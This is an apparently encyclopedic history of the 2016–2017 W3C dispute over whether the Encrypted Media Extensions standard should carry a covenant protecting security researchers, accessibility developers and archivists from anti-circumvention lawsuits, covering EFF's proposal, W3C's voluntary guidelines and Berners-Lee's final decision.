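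Another objection was that companies outside W3C could still sue. EFF replied that there was "a big difference between 'useless' and 'incomplete'" and that W3C's members made up a very large share of those with the right to sue. Halpin reports that all the major browser makers had joined the group, and three of them, Google, Microsoft and Apple, made the DRM used in their own browsers. This supports EFF's point, because promises from those three would have removed much of the risk for researchers who studied their products, as long as the companies stayed in the group.

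EFF's FAQ also answered the question "Why defend piracy?" by explaining that companies would keep every claim against people who made unauthorized copies or helped others make them. Doctorow reported that EFF had analyzed 46 major court decisions involving anti-circumvention claims and that the covenant would not have prevented any of those cases. EFF's letter to the Advisory Committee specified that every case could have gone ahead even if the plaintiff had signed the covenant.

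A case that can go ahead on other claims may still be harder to win without the DMCA claim. Someone who sells a program for copying films, without copying any, breaks the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools. A company bound by the covenant would have to argue something else, such as that the seller contributed to customers' infringement. EFF's reply was therefore convincing about people who sell pirated films, but less so about people who sell the tools. The survey also provides little evidence about researchers. Halpin cites EFF's list of cases as evidence of more than fifty court cases against security research, but Doctorow described the list as covering anti-circumvention claims in general.

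In Tom's Hardware's *W3C Responds To WHATWG’s Demand For Legal Protection For EME Security Researchers*, Coralie Mercier, W3C's head of communications, said that W3C set technical standards and could not stop any country from prosecuting researchers. She noted that EFF was suing the US government to invalidate section 1201. Tom's Hardware answered that the proposal was only for companies to promise not to sue, which W3C could require. EFF agreed that the law should change, and said Berners-Lee did too, but it expected reform to take years.

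Watson called his work on EME a technical refactoring of something the web already did, and said he didn't consider such "practical engineering work" a statement on the political issues. Doctorow told Singer that W3C had proved to be "the very best place" to deal with software patents that interfered with standards. Singer thanked him for the compliment but did not accept the comparison.

The patent policy showed that W3C could make a legal promise a condition of joining a group. But in return for that promise, each company could use the others' essential patents without paying. Under the covenant, companies would have given up claims against outsiders and rivals and received much less. They might have gained from better security research, but each could hope to get that without promising anything. This probably explains their reluctance better than any rule about what a technical body may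 discuss.

### Whether researchers needed a binding promise

Watson (2016) called independent research "very likely" the most powerful tool for reducing risk, though not the only one. A company could also pay outside experts to examine its CDM. Several CDM makers offered rewards for vulnerabilities in any of their products, which he took as implicit permission to look for them, and he suggested that these companies might make the permission explicit. He favored giving researchers "some certainty", but wrote that discussions earlier that year had made clear that a legally binding covenant "was not going to work". He complained that EFF and others showed little interest in alternatives.

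A month earlier, Watson (2016) had written that researchers seemed unlikely to fear a lawsuit from a company that was offering to pay them for finding flaws, though he thought W3C could usefully study the question. EFF praised reward programs but did not think EFF should tell companies how to spend their money. It wanted researchers to be free to negotiate the terms of disclosure, which it said they could not do while a company could silence them with a legal threat. Felten's experience in 2001 supports EFF's argument, since the music industry threatened him over watermarks that it had offered a prize for breaking.

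W3C also pointed to a new, limited exemption for security researchers, which the US Copyright Office had granted in 2015 after petitions from EFF and many others. EFF replied that the exemption would not take effect until October 2016 and that, like other such exemptions, it would last only two years, would not cover tools and would apply only in the United States.

EFF's evidence that the law deterred research came mostly from other products. With the covenant, EFF circulated statements that researchers had made to the Copyright Office about cars, voting machines and medical devices. Jay Radcliffe, a consultant at the security company Rapid7 who has type 1 diabetes, said he had followed his lawyer's advice not to examine several insulin pumps. He thought pumps were too unsafe to use without such research, so he injected himself with needles instead. Radcliffe and the others were asking for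 an exemption, which gave them a reason to stress the harm, but he had no obvious reason to make up such a specific decision.

In June 2016 researchers in Israel and Germany disclosed a serious flaw in Chrome's implementation of EME and said they would look at other browsers next. EFF cited the discovery as proof that EME needed scrutiny. The disclosure also showed that some researchers would publish without a covenant, though not how many others stayed away. The statements from other fields suggest that some would stay away.

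### The talks and the charter extension

The covenant came before W3C's members because the charter of the group writing EME, now called the HTML Media Extensions Working Group, was due to expire on March 31, 2016. According to EFF, W3C polled its members about renewing the charter, and EFF filed a formal objection asking W3C to make the covenant a condition of renewal.

EFF overstated the effect when it later wrote that enough members had backed the change "that the charter could not be renewed". Formal objections left W3C without consensus, but the Director could still extend the charter, and he eventually did. Before the extension, W3C set up a task force, which it described as lasting several months and producing hundreds of emails. EFF spoke of 90 days of discussion.

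EFF took its case to the public in January. Schneier (2016), a security expert, endorsed the covenant in *Fighting DRM in the W3C*, writing that it would not undo W3C's "terrible decision" to work on DRM but was "a step in the right direction". EFF also consulted him and two other prominent researchers, Matt Blaze and Matthew Green, at the request of a body it called "the AB", presumably W3C's Advisory Board. All three agreed that a standards body considering something like EME should adopt at least this precaution. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, said that an open standard involving DRM needed such an agreement.

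Yandex proposed a different version during these talks, probably the "slightly different version" that W3C said came from another member. In an email preserved in a reply by Doctorow (2017), Watson compared the Yandex proposal to a later one that would have protected only privacy and security researchers. He recalled that there had been "little interest".

The Yandex version matters because EFF's covenant covered much more than security research. In May 2016 Doctorow wrote that members had seemed to be moving toward agreement on the risk to researchers but had not yet discussed rival players in detail. If he was right, a narrower promise might have had a better chance. Watson's recollection is evidence against this, as is his remark that a binding covenant was not going to work. Both men had a stake in the outcome, and neither gave numbers.

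The Advisory Committee met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March. (Halpin's paper gives April, but W3C and Willis both give March.) The Free Software Foundation, which wanted W3C to drop EME altogether, organized a protest outside. Day Against DRM's *From the Web to the streets* puts attendance at about 75 and describes the protest as the largest ever held at W3C. Police ejected a small group in Anonymous masks who tried to enter the meeting. Halpin, still on W3C's staff, spoke at the protest and pledged to resign if W3C accepted DRM.

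Inside, members heard presentations on the covenant but did not reach agreement. Doctorow wrote that Berners-Lee then considered three possibilities:

1. Require members to sign some version of the covenant before the group could continue.
2. Let the group continue, but withhold the finished standard until it had agreed on a covenant.
3. Let the group continue without a covenant.

Berners-Lee chose the third option. Doctorow thought Berners-Lee had rejected the first because there was no consensus and the second because the group had not yet discussed it. W3C's *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* announced an extension to the end of September. It said the original reasons for working on EME still applied, repeated W3C's support for the TAG statement, and said a new Technology and Policy Interest Group would keep looking at anti-circumvention law.

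### The exit condition and the ruling on scope

Doctorow now argued for the second possibility, which he called an exit condition. On May 4 he asked the working group to discuss what sort of covenant it could accept before EME became a Recommendation. EFF also wrote to Advisory Committee members asking them to oppose any renewal in September that did not include the condition.

An exit condition would have left the promise's wording open, which made it easier to support than EFF's own text. But a deadlock over the wording would have held up the standard, and EFF could have caused one as easily as Netflix could. The threat of delay was also weaker than it looked, because almost every major browser had already shipped EME. Delay would have denied the companies W3C's endorsement without stopping them from using the technology.

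On May 23, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, who chaired the group, circulated a timetable with a deadline of June 9 for the last substantive changes to EME and a target of July 5 for a Candidate Recommendation, the next stage of the process. Doctorow asked him to add a discussion of the covenant. Cotton refused about half an hour later. He wrote that the covenant was "NOT in the scope" of the charter, and that if the Director had wanted the group to take it on, he would have added it when he extended the charter in March.

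Doctorow (2016) replied that he had only been trying to save time, because he expected W3C to add an exit condition in September. He later publicly called the ruling a veto. W3C objected that chairs had no veto and said Cotton had correctly applied the charter.

Cotton was right about the rules, since a group could work only on what its charter covered. But the ruling left EFF with few places to pursue the promise. W3C wrote in June that the Advisory Committee had stopped looking for consensus, and it recommended the proposed policy group for broader discussion. By August 1, according to Halpin, members had failed to agree even on creating that group. W3C had accepted that its policy should protect outside testing, but no W3C body was working on a rule to do so.

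W3C published the Candidate Recommendation in July, as planned. (Halpin's paper calls it the Proposed Recommendation, which is a later stage.) Doctorow filed a formal objection within days, according to Threatpost's *Digital Rights Advocates Call for Investigation Around W3C’s DRM Extension*.

W3C had said in June that the group was "not up for charter renewal in September", because its specifications were moving toward completion. This contradicted its announcement that the extension ran only until the end of September. As the date approached, EFF reported that some 20 members had pledged to block another renewal unless it protected researchers. Berners-Lee overruled the objections in January 2017, when W3C promised voluntary guidelines instead.

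### The researchers' letter and Halpin's objection

In March 2016, EFF opened a letter for security researchers to sign. According to EFF's later appeal for signatures, the letter asked Berners-Lee and Jaffe to make any further work on EME depend on rules protecting the open web from anti-circumvention law. More than 100 people signed, including Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system; Ross Anderson of Cambridge University; and Katie Moussouris, who co-edited an international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities. EFF's published list also included students, lawyers and a retiree, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of expert opinion, but the prominent names show that the covenant had support among professional security researchers.

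Some browser engineers agreed. In September the WHATWG, a group that maintained its own version of the HTML standard, warned that the web could "ill afford" to discourage research on browsers. Ian Hickson, who had called EME unethical in 2012, signed the statement with engineers from Opera and Mozilla. They described the covenant as a simple agreement not to sue security researchers, but EFF's text also protected rival players and tools for changing how a film looked.

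On August 1, Halpin, writing as an individual, filed a formal objection that did not require W3C to adopt the covenant. He thought W3C should not standardize EME at all. If it did, he wanted browsers to disable EME by default and turn it on only after warning users and getting their permission. He said that many Firefox users had received a CDM in a silent update. Disabling EME by default would be a technical change to the text, so his demand suited W3C's process better than EFF's demand did.

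Watson replied that Firefox's sandbox, whose code anyone could inspect, already kept the CDM from accessing the user's files. He preferred a design so safe that it needed no warning. He argued that websites would have a reason to choose safer options if browsers asked permission only for riskier ones. Halpin answered that no browser sandbox was perfect and that he knew of no thorough independent analysis of Firefox's.

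Singer argued that the risks Halpin had cited fell mainly on researchers: "Users and security researchers are not the same people." Halpin replied that users would be harmed if researchers could not check the software. He was applying the TAG's reasoning from the previous November to a particular component.

Cotton asked whether Halpin could accept the existing language, which said the browser might ask for consent when it received a request to use a DRM system. Cotton believed making consent mandatory would be a "breaking change" and force the group to publish another Candidate Recommendation. Halpin refused because the existing language permitted a warning but did not require one. A warning would have given users a choice but would not have protected anyone who took the CDM apart.

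### Whether the members ever voted

W3C and EFF gave different accounts of how the covenant failed. In a June 2016 post, W3C wrote that a "large majority" of its members did not want to accept it, and that the version members "voted on" differed from the one EFF had made public. W3C also wrote that an "overwhelming majority of participants" had rejected the proposal, but did not say how many had participated.

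In July 2017, EFF (2017) said that the question of a covenant "was never put to the W3C membership" and that W3C had never issued a call for consensus on one. It asked W3C to formally poll the members on whether to negotiate a covenant before EME became a standard. Halpin, who sided with EFF but had worked inside W3C, also wrote that the covenant never came to an official vote and that W3C decided at the Advisory Committee meeting not to hold one.

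The two accounts may be compatible. W3C's rules reserved formal votes for elections and appeals, so "voted on" could refer to a show of hands, an informal survey or members' answers to the poll on the charter. Most respondents could have opposed the covenant even though W3C never formally reviewed it, in which case EFF was right about the procedure and W3C may have been right about what most respondents thought.

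W3C's other statements are more cautious. When W3C announced the extension in spring 2016, it said only that "no consensus has yet emerged" and did not mention a vote or a majority. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) described the covenant as a request "from a minority of Members". This is consistent with EFF's September 2016 figure of about 20 members, or around 4% of the membership if W3C was then near its 2017 size of 475. But EFF was counting members who had promised to object. Others may have supported the covenant without promising to object, or may have had no opinion.

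The public record includes the covenant text EFF published and the reasons given by employees of Netflix and Apple. It also shows that Berners-Lee extended the charter without the covenant and that Cotton refused to discuss it. It does not include a tally of members' answers, the question they were asked, or the exact text they were considering. Outsiders also cannot tell how many opponents objected to any binding promise and how many objected only to protecting rival players. A narrower covenant would have satisfied the second group.

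W3C defended keeping the Advisory Committee's discussions confidential, saying this let members speak frankly about business and technical matters. Doctorow published EFF's contributions but said he could not disclose the rest. A reader of W3C's blog who asked for the exact wording of every failed covenant was told that members had not reached consensus, but was not given the texts. The 2017 decision linked to EFF's version on a wiki in the members' area of W3C's website.

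## Voluntary guidelines and a last compromise, January–June 2017

On January 27, 2017, Philippe Le Hégaret, W3C's project manager, told the group writing EME that Berners-Lee had overruled the objections to its charter extension. Berners-Lee had asked W3C's staff for a solution that supporters and objectors could both accept, but the staff had not found one. They would now write guidelines on how companies should treat people who report security flaws, using Netflix's existing policy as a starting point.

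Doctorow (2017) replied the next day, asking whether EME would have to wait for this work or could become a standard with no protection in place. Yandex's representative, Chaals, asked the same question and trusted that W3C would at least publish the guidelines first. W3C did, but in a factsheet issued with the announcement, W3C (2017) explained that compliance was voluntary and that it could not enforce the guidelines. Any later requirement would not apply to work already under way, so the companies writing EME would be exempt.

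W3C suggested that the guidelines might become stricter over time. Its patent policy had also begun as a note, and W3C had made it mandatory for new groups only after a policy group and the members had worked on it. Members might likewise make the guidelines a binding condition of joining a working group one day, but W3C gave no timetable.

In *On EME in HTML5*, a W3C blog post from February 2017, Berners-Lee gave his view of why the covenant had failed. He wrote that historians might point to EME's lack of leverage, and to the difference between the companies in the working group and those likely to sue. The first explanation fits the fact that browsers had already adopted EME. EFF's view that DRM makers could sue more easily than film studios counts against the second. Berners-Lee agreed that section 1201 put innocent researchers at risk. He urged the public to press companies to adopt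 the guidelines and invited examples of researchers who had run into trouble.

### The terms of the template

W3C (2017) published the guidelines on March 2 as a Team Submission, a type of document that carries no endorsement and commits W3C to no further work. They were a template that a company could copy into its own policy. In the introduction, Le Hégaret accepted something that EFF had long argued: some researchers were reluctant to report flaws, particularly when someone could interpret their work as breaking a copyright lock. The template had five terms:

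1. The company agrees not to sue the researcher, recommend a law-enforcement investigation or cooperate with one, if the disclosure meets the criteria.
2. The company requests a reasonable time, usually no more than 90 days, before the researcher publishes the details.
3. The company requests enough detail to identify and reproduce the flaw.
4. The company agrees to confirm within a reasonable time that it has received the report (3 days, for example) and that the report is valid (10 days, for example).
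5. The company requests that the researcher make a reasonable effort not to disrupt services, access customers' data or destroy data.

A company could not add further restrictions on disclosure, apart from customary terms on matters such as payment and choice of law.

In one respect this promise was broader than EFF's covenant, which covered only anti-circumvention claims. A company that adopted the template would agree not to bring any kind of suit against a researcher who met the criteria, and not to take part in any criminal investigation.

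The problem was the criteria. Terms 2, 3 and 5 were requests, but because the promise in term 1 depended on them, a researcher who declined a request would probably lose the protection. A company that missed its own deadlines faced no penalty. The template did not provide for anyone to settle disputes over whether a researcher had met the criteria, and it did not stop a company from withdrawing the policy later. A researcher who had relied on the policy might still have had a defense, but would have had to argue it in court.

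On March 16, W3C sent EME to its members for final review. In the notice, Le Hégaret (2017) offered the template as the response to the objection that EME lacked a covenant, and asked members to comment on it.

### The argument over conditions

EFF had attacked the plan before any text existed. It wrote that a company may tell researchers how it would like to hear about bugs, but that this is different from telling them "Do it our way or we'll sue." EFF thought W3C was a good place to write advice on disclosure, and said it would have welcomed the project if W3C had not also been standardizing an interface to DRM. *The World Wide Web Consortium wants to give companies a veto over* (2017), published on Boing Boing, which Doctorow co-edited, complained that companies would now agree on "loose guidelines about which whistleblowers will be permitted".

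EFF went too far when it accused W3C of deliberately creating legal jeopardy. The right to sue came from the DMCA and similar laws, and a company that adopted the template would have had less freedom to sue than a company with no policy. But EFF was right that a conditional promise still lets the company sue anyone who does not meet the conditions, including a researcher with a good reason to publish early.

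In *W3C misses the point with inadequate security guidance*, the Free Software Foundation's anti-DRM campaign, Defective by Design, argued that such policies could also help companies portray researchers as irresponsible for breaking the terms to protect the public. It gave no example, but the concern is plausible because courts weigh notice to the copyright owner when they apply the DMCA's exception for encryption research. If 90 days became the accepted norm, a company could cite it against someone who had waited 30.

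Rich Kulawiec, a security researcher, objected to waiting at all. On W3C's comment mailing list, Kulawiec (2017) argued that researchers were not a company's employees or customers and owed it nothing. Someone else might already have found the same flaw and be exploiting it. If researchers kept quiet, users could not disable the faulty software or watch it more closely while waiting for a repair. He favored immediate publication, except in the few cases where it would substantially harm others, and he wanted researchers to decide which cases those were.

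Le Hégaret (2017) replied that the 90 days were meant to balance existing rules against researchers' needs. Watson (2017), of Netflix, said the guidelines were for researchers who chose to notify the company first, and that companies were better off with policies than without them. He agreed that researchers were best placed to judge whether immediate publication was more responsible, and he did not want W3C to rule on it. Livingood (2017), of Comcast, liked that the draft used the word "disclosure" without labeling any kind of disclosure responsible.

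Watson's answer conceded more than the template did. If researchers are the best judges of when to publish, it is hard to see why they should lose their protection from lawsuits for deciding not to wait. W3C could have recommended a 90-day wait and still asked companies not to sue those who published sooner. Watson suggested the guidelines might be clearer on this point but did not propose extending the promise not to sue to researchers who published at once.

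Few people took part in the discussion. W3C's archive of the comment list holds six messages from March 2017 and one from April, in which Halpin proposed to "reset" the process. He later wrote in his paper on the dispute that the template "failed to have any support (much less adoption)", since most companies already had disclosure policies. Halpin overstated the lack of support, because Livingood liked the template's wording and W3C's own architecture group found some value in it.

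### The TAG's assessment

The TAG was well placed to judge the template, which responded to the TAG's own 2015 resolution. On April 14, Hadley Beeman posted *Feedback from the TAG* (Beeman, 2017), giving the members' first thoughts, which did not yet have the group's formal consensus. The members worried that a CDM might gather more information than it needed and that users could neither limit nor audit what it did. They saw two remedies, confining the CDM in a sandbox and giving researchers "a free hand" to disclose its flaws within industry best practices.

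Beeman (2017) sent Le Hégaret the TAG's comments on April 27, after the TAG had discussed the template in person. The TAG called the template a useful contribution but "not sufficient to adequately protect security researchers". It thought the template dealt only with accidental flaws, which the company and the researcher would both want to fix, and was unlikely to help someone who discovered that a company had deliberately built a product to take sensitive data from users' computers.

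Kulawiec had made a similar point with real cases, such as the advertising software Lenovo had installed on new PCs, which undermined encrypted web connections. A company in that position may regard the behavior as a feature. Under the template, a researcher would have to send the company a full report and usually wait up to 90 days, and the company would decide whether the report was valid.

Watson thought the TAG had misunderstood EME. He said the design was meant to keep a malicious CDM from harming users unless the maker of the browser or operating system colluded or was negligent, and he asked for details of any loophole so he could close it. This is a fair answer when different companies make the CDM and the sandbox, as with Adobe's CDM in Firefox, but it is less reassuring when Google, Microsoft or Apple makes both, because no other company then acts as a check.

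Le Hégaret replied to the TAG the same day. He accepted that sandboxing worked less well on mobile devices than on desktops, and he suspected that set-top boxes did not use it. But he thought the best remedy was to change the law. He wrote that the staff had already considered making a covenant mandatory and had concluded that "the most interesting part of our Members" was unlikely to sign even a refined version. He also raised the problem of who would decide, under any such covenant, what counted as security research.

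He could not say whether work on the template would go on, partly because EFF and others thought it might do more harm than good. (The version that W3C published in November 2026, by Onofri and Lumini (2026), in *W3C Standards Vulnerability Disclosure & Handling Process and Policy*, covers flaws in W3C's specifications and excludes flaws in software.)

### Hall's narrow covenant

On June 28, after the members' review but before Berners-Lee's ruling, Joseph Lorenzo Hall tried again to secure a binding covenant. Hall was chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on internet policy. In an email to Berners-Lee, copied to the Advisory Committee and the working group, Hall (2017) proposed a covenant that would protect only researchers who examined implementations of W3C specifications for privacy and security flaws. He believed there had been 23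 objections, enough for Berners-Lee to say that a covenant had substantial support. He wrote that his compromise would leave everyone "a little upset", which he preferred to leaving some people very upset and others not at all.

Hall's proposal dropped EFF's protection for rival players and for tools that altered a film for disabled viewers, but it covered all W3C specifications, not only those involving DRM. His example was research on a browser feature that reported a device's battery level. Browsers removed the feature after researchers showed that it threatened privacy. This example shows the value of such research better than the legal danger, because studying the feature did not require breaking a copyright lock. Hall offered only an outline and did not say exactly who would sign, whether signatories could withdraw, or whether researchers would have to notify the company first.

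EFF turned the proposal down about an hour and a half later. Doctorow (2017) praised it as only the second meaningful compromise anyone had offered, EFF's own covenant being the first. He gave three main reasons for refusing:

- If a W3C standard gave companies new legal rights, W3C should do everything feasible to undo that effect. Hall assumed that W3C could limit the use of anti-circumvention law but did not use that power fully, and companies could still sue competitors who had broken no other law.
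- The proposal did nothing for people who adapted technology for disabled users.
- It was too narrow even for security research, because flaws that did not affect privacy could also be used to attack web users.

The last reason seems to rest on a misreading, since Hall had written "privacy and security flaws". The second was stronger, because the Royal National Institute for Blind People, Vision Australia, Braillenet and Benetech all supported protection for accessibility work, and EFF would have had to leave them out. W3C had replied to them in March that captions worked with EME and that adjusting colors or reducing flashes was outside the specification's scope.

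Doctorow then asked Netflix, the film and music industries' trade associations, and the browser and DRM makers what they thought of Hall's idea. EME's supporters had argued that a W3C standard would protect privacy better than DRM built outside W3C. Doctorow wrote that a company's privacy promise meant little if the company would not agree to leave alone the people who exposed it for breaking that promise.

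Eighteen minutes later, Watson (2017) compared the idea to Yandex's unsuccessful proposal and said he had nothing new to add. In a message that Doctorow quoted, Jaffe told Hall that neither Netflix nor EFF supported the idea and that earlier compromises had also failed to win support. Doctorow answered that Hall's proposal was different because it would "materially improve EME", although he had just declined to support it. In July Halpin (2017) lamented that W3C had "more or less ignored" the efforts of both EFF and CDT to protect researchers, although EFF had helped W3C ignore Hall's proposal.

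### Whether each side refused a good deal

Hall's proposal contained only part of the covenant EFF wanted, but for EFF it was better than the template. EFF had told members in 2016 that protection could be incomplete without being useless, and this applied to Hall's proposal too. A narrow covenant would have taken nothing from disabled users or rival developers, and EFF could have kept campaigning for them. EFF had reason to worry that the rest of the covenant might be harder to win once W3C had settled the popular part of the argument, but by June 2017 it had little prospect of getting the whole covenant.

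Still, EFF probably did not lose an agreement, since Netflix showed no interest and Le Hégaret had already predicted that the most important members would refuse even a refined text. EFF did give up the chance to make those members refuse openly. Several of their objections had concerned piracy and rival players, and a covenant limited to security research would have answered most of those. If EFF had accepted, Jaffe could not have told Hall that both sides opposed his idea, and Berners-Lee's decision would have been harder to explain.

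A binding promise would have had a real drawback for the companies, though perhaps a small one. Someone could publish a tool for copying films and call it a demonstration of a flaw, and the company might have lost its quickest way to stop it. Le Hégaret had raised this problem of definition. But Watson had said in 2016 that vendors' reward programs already implied permission to look for flaws, and W3C had taken its template from Netflix's own policy. A company that intended to leave honest researchers alone would mainly have given up the option of changing its mind by signing a covenant. The parties could also have combined the two approaches by making the promise binding and requiring advance notice in most cases, but neither Watson nor Doctorow suggested this.

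The companies also had little to gain by agreeing. W3C had twice let the work continue without a covenant, so they could expect it to publish the standard without one. Their refusal made sense as bargaining, but it weakened their claim that they did not want to threaten researchers.

Halpin's paper describes another way to settle the dispute. He thought it would be enough for Microsoft, Google, Apple and Netflix to change their disclosure policies. Each would promise not to pursue researchers who audited its software or users who had not infringed copyright, and a neutral third party would judge whether the policy was good enough. This would have provided the outside judge that the template lacked and helped some of the disabled users whom Hall left out. But the policies would still have been voluntary, and each company could presumably have changed its policy again.

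Yandex's version is the hardest to compare because its text is not public. In 2016 Doctorow listed it among the covenants that members might have to sign, which suggests that it was binding. But when Watson brought it up a year later, Doctorow had to ask whether it was binding. The entries below for EFF's covenant follow its published text.

| Version | Who is bound | Acts protected | Conditions on the researcher | Enforceability |
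|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF's covenant, 2016 | Everyone taking part in a W3C group that works on DRM | Breaking a lock, publishing a non-compliant implementation, disclosing a flaw; protected from anti-circumvention suits only | None | Binding and irrevocable |
| Yandex's version, 2016 | Not public | Similar to Hall's, according to Watson | Not public | Probably binding |
| W3C staff template, March 2017 | Any organization that chooses to adopt it | Finding and disclosing security and privacy flaws; protected from all suits by that organization | Usually up to 90 days' notice, enough detail to reproduce the flaw, reasonable care with services and data | W3C cannot enforce it, and the organization can withdraw it |
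| Hall's proposal, June 2017 | Not specified; presumably W3C members | Examining implementations of W3C specifications for privacy and security flaws | None stated | Meant to be binding, but Hall offered no legal text |

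## The Director's decision and the members' vote, July–September 2017

On July 6, 2017, eight days after Hall proposed his compromise, Le Hégaret announced that Berners-Lee had approved EME as a W3C standard. W3C grouped the objections from the final review under seven headings. Berners-Lee considered four of them addressed, overruled two and ruled the last out of scope.

Three of the seven headings came from formal objections filed in 2016 by Halpin, Ruben Rodriguez and Wendy Seltzer, W3C's legal counsel. Cotton closed all three objections without action that September and passed them to the Director. Cotton wrote that they would require substantive changes or an end to the work, repeated points Berners-Lee had already rejected, or lacked support in the group. Doctorow called this "procedurally ill-advised". Most of the other headings matched objections that Doctorow filed for EFF on March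 23, 2017, a week after the final review began.

### User protection, free software and the undefined CDM

Halpin wanted browsers to keep EME off until the user agreed to turn it on. In April 2017, having heard of no decision, Halpin filed this objection again and pointed out that W3C had insisted on user control in WebRTC, its standard for video calls. The Ethereum Foundation, a W3C member that supports the Ethereum blockchain, also objected. Pitts (2017), in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*, complained on its behalf that browser makers had already installed closed and potentially insecure DRM on people's computers.

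Berners-Lee answered that the specification already protected users but that its rules for CDMs were spread over several sections. At his request, the editor gathered them into a new section called "CDM Constraints". One rule, quoted in Streaming Media's *Status Update*, required browser makers to ensure that a CDM did not access anything "not reasonably required" for playing the film. W3C conceded that because CDMs were closed, the specification "cannot technically enforce a complete protection for users".

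The new section made the rules easier to find, but the ruling did not say why browsers should not ask for consent. Halpin (2017) complained three days later that W3C had ignored a technical request within its scope. He added that nobody could tell whether a CDM obeyed the rules, because inspecting one was illegal. That overstates the law, which has some exceptions, but W3C was not checking either, since its test suite, according to Halpin's paper, did not cover the privacy rules.

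Halpin also doubted that a sandbox would contain a faulty CDM, since browsers run several websites in one process with shared memory. This objection applies poorly to Firefox, because Mozilla put the CDM in its own sandbox. But Berners-Lee had acknowledged on W3C's blog in February that EME did not define how far sandboxing protected the user. The new section mentioned a sandbox as one way to meet the constraints, so users still depended on each browser maker's design.

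The second heading concerned free software. *Formal objection* (Doctorow, 2017), one of the March objections, explained that programmers normally deal with a proprietary component by taking it apart and writing an open replacement. Anyone who did this to a CDM risked a lawsuit under section 1201. Berners-Lee considered the objection addressed because open-source browsers could implement EME with Clear Key, someone might write a more suitable CDM in the future, and no browser had to support EME. These points were true, but Doctorow's objection was about the CDMs that films required. Those were closed, and the ruling did not reduce the legal risk of replacing them.

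The third objection, *Formal objection* (gvlx, 2017), came from a member of the public using a GitHub username. It demanded that W3C hold EME back until a new group had written a matching specification for CDMs, and publish the two together. Berners-Lee overruled this as a reason to delay the first version but wanted to keep the issue open for later ones. He said the working group had tried to define a common interface for CDMs but had considered it out of scope for the first version. This was a weak reason, since W3C set the group's scope. W3C could have made the stronger argument that a specification complete enough for anyone to write a working CDM would have revealed what DRM vendors needed to hide, so they would probably not have followed it. A common interface between browsers and CDMs would have been more realistic and would have helped new browsers, but gvlx had asked for much more.

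### The missing covenant

EFF, the Ethereum Foundation and many others objected that EME still had no covenant. Berners-Lee said he had supported the idea and that W3C had tried and failed several times to find consensus on EFF's text or a variation of it. He overruled the objection because members had strongly supported a charter that did not mention a covenant, and the group had done what the charter required. He did not think a request from a minority should block the result.

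The appeal to the charter is weaker than it sounds, since in 2013 members had reviewed protected content as one item in a charter for all of HTML. Halpin attacked the reasoning about consensus, writing that Berners-Lee could as easily have said there was no consensus for making EME a standard, given an unprecedented number of formal objections. Both proposals lacked consensus, but only the covenant failed for that reason. W3C had explained the difference in 2016, saying that when members disagreed, it generally let an existing group continue the work in its charter. EFF therefore needed members to agree to the covenant, but work on EME could continue without such agreement.

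W3C recommended that companies not use the DMCA or similar laws "to prevent security and privacy research" on EME or its implementations. Unlike in the staff's template, W3C did not ask researchers to give notice or wait 90 days. W3C also wrote that it did not intend to provide "a technical hook" for legal claims that went beyond copyright infringement. A researcher could have cited these statements in court, but they contained no promise from any company.

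### Accessibility experts on both sides

Six accessibility organizations had let Doctorow name them as concerned for people who bypass EME to add features for disabled viewers. One was Benetech, a US nonprofit that makes books accessible. W3C had its own accessibility experts, led by Judy Brewer, who directed its Web Accessibility Initiative.

*EME and accessibility* (2017) reported that W3C's tests had found no barriers to captions, transcripts or audio description. The specification recommended sending these unencrypted. If a service encrypted them anyway, the browser had to receive them decrypted. The evidence on this point was good, and EFF accepted in its appeal that EME did more than other DRM systems to accommodate such material.

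EFF was asking who could produce accessibility material. In his objection, Doctorow described a browser that used speech recognition to caption an uncaptioned film, and a website that scanned video for flashes that might cause seizures. About one person in 4,000, he wrote, relies on a standard test for such flashes, but the test does not catch every danger and not every video goes through it. EFF argued that nobody could find the flashes in 10 million hours of video by hand, and that a computer could do it only if someone first bypassed the DRM.

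W3C replied that researchers could develop all these tools on unencrypted video and then arrange permission with the company that hosted the encrypted films. If a host's captions were poor, W3C wrote, the host "might need encouragement" to improve them. Getting permission is practical for a captioning firm with a contract, but much less so for a volunteer whose tool is meant to work on every streaming service. If a host refuses, its viewers can be left without the tool.

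In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Are Internet Standards Standing in the Way of Digital Accessibility?*, Brewer said she thought software on the viewer's machine could reduce flashes even if the video file carried no warning of them. That would work where the CDM passes decoded pictures to the browser, but probably not where it sends them straight to protected display hardware. When pressed on automation, she conceded that one could construct "very particular use cases" in which it conflicted with DRM. She said that media companies were responsible for making their films accessible and that the public should hold them to it.

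Benetech's *Why We Are Voting Against the W3C Decision on Encrypted Media Extensions* (2017) called the arguments of "our friends in the accessibility field" unconvincing and asked for the same kind of protection that W3C already gave against patent claims. Benetech had reason for its distrust, since it had spent more than a decade fighting the effects of DRM on accessible media, but its statement did not identify any fault in W3C's tests.

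Berners-Lee ruled that EME was a better alternative for people with disabilities and had the group clarify the text on captions. In February he had written that DRM prevented independent developers from adding accessibility features, such as changing the playback speed. A reader pointed out that the video element could already change the speed in browsers with DRM, and the July ruling listed this feature among EME's advantages. The example was a bad one, but Berners-Lee did not answer his own general point about independent developers in the ruling.

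### New browsers and archives

The sixth objection was that EME would shut out new competitors. Doctorow repeated EFF's complaint that every new browser would depend on the few companies able to supply a CDM. Brave, a recent entrant to the browser market, voted against publication.

Berners-Lee considered this objection addressed. He said that newcomers had previously needed to support plug-ins and ask users to install them, and that some recent browsers from outside the working group had managed to support EME with a popular CDM. This proves that some newcomers could get a CDM, but not that all could, or on what terms. EFF complained that browser makers had to promise in their licenses to restrict lawful uses, for example by stopping viewers in some European countries from watching videos available in others. In its appeal, EFF added that newcomers usually succeed by doing something established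 companies dislike, as Netflix had by mailing DVDs. A browser with a licensed CDM could compete on speed or design, but would have to play films the way its licensor wanted.

The last heading was archiving. Many libraries have a legal right to copy works for preservation. Doctorow explained that each library had to build its own tools because the US exemptions for archives did not cover sharing them. The German National Library voted against EME. In a statement in Boing Boing's *Internet Archive* (2017), the Internet Archive said EME was "dangerous to the open web" without protection for activities such as archiving.

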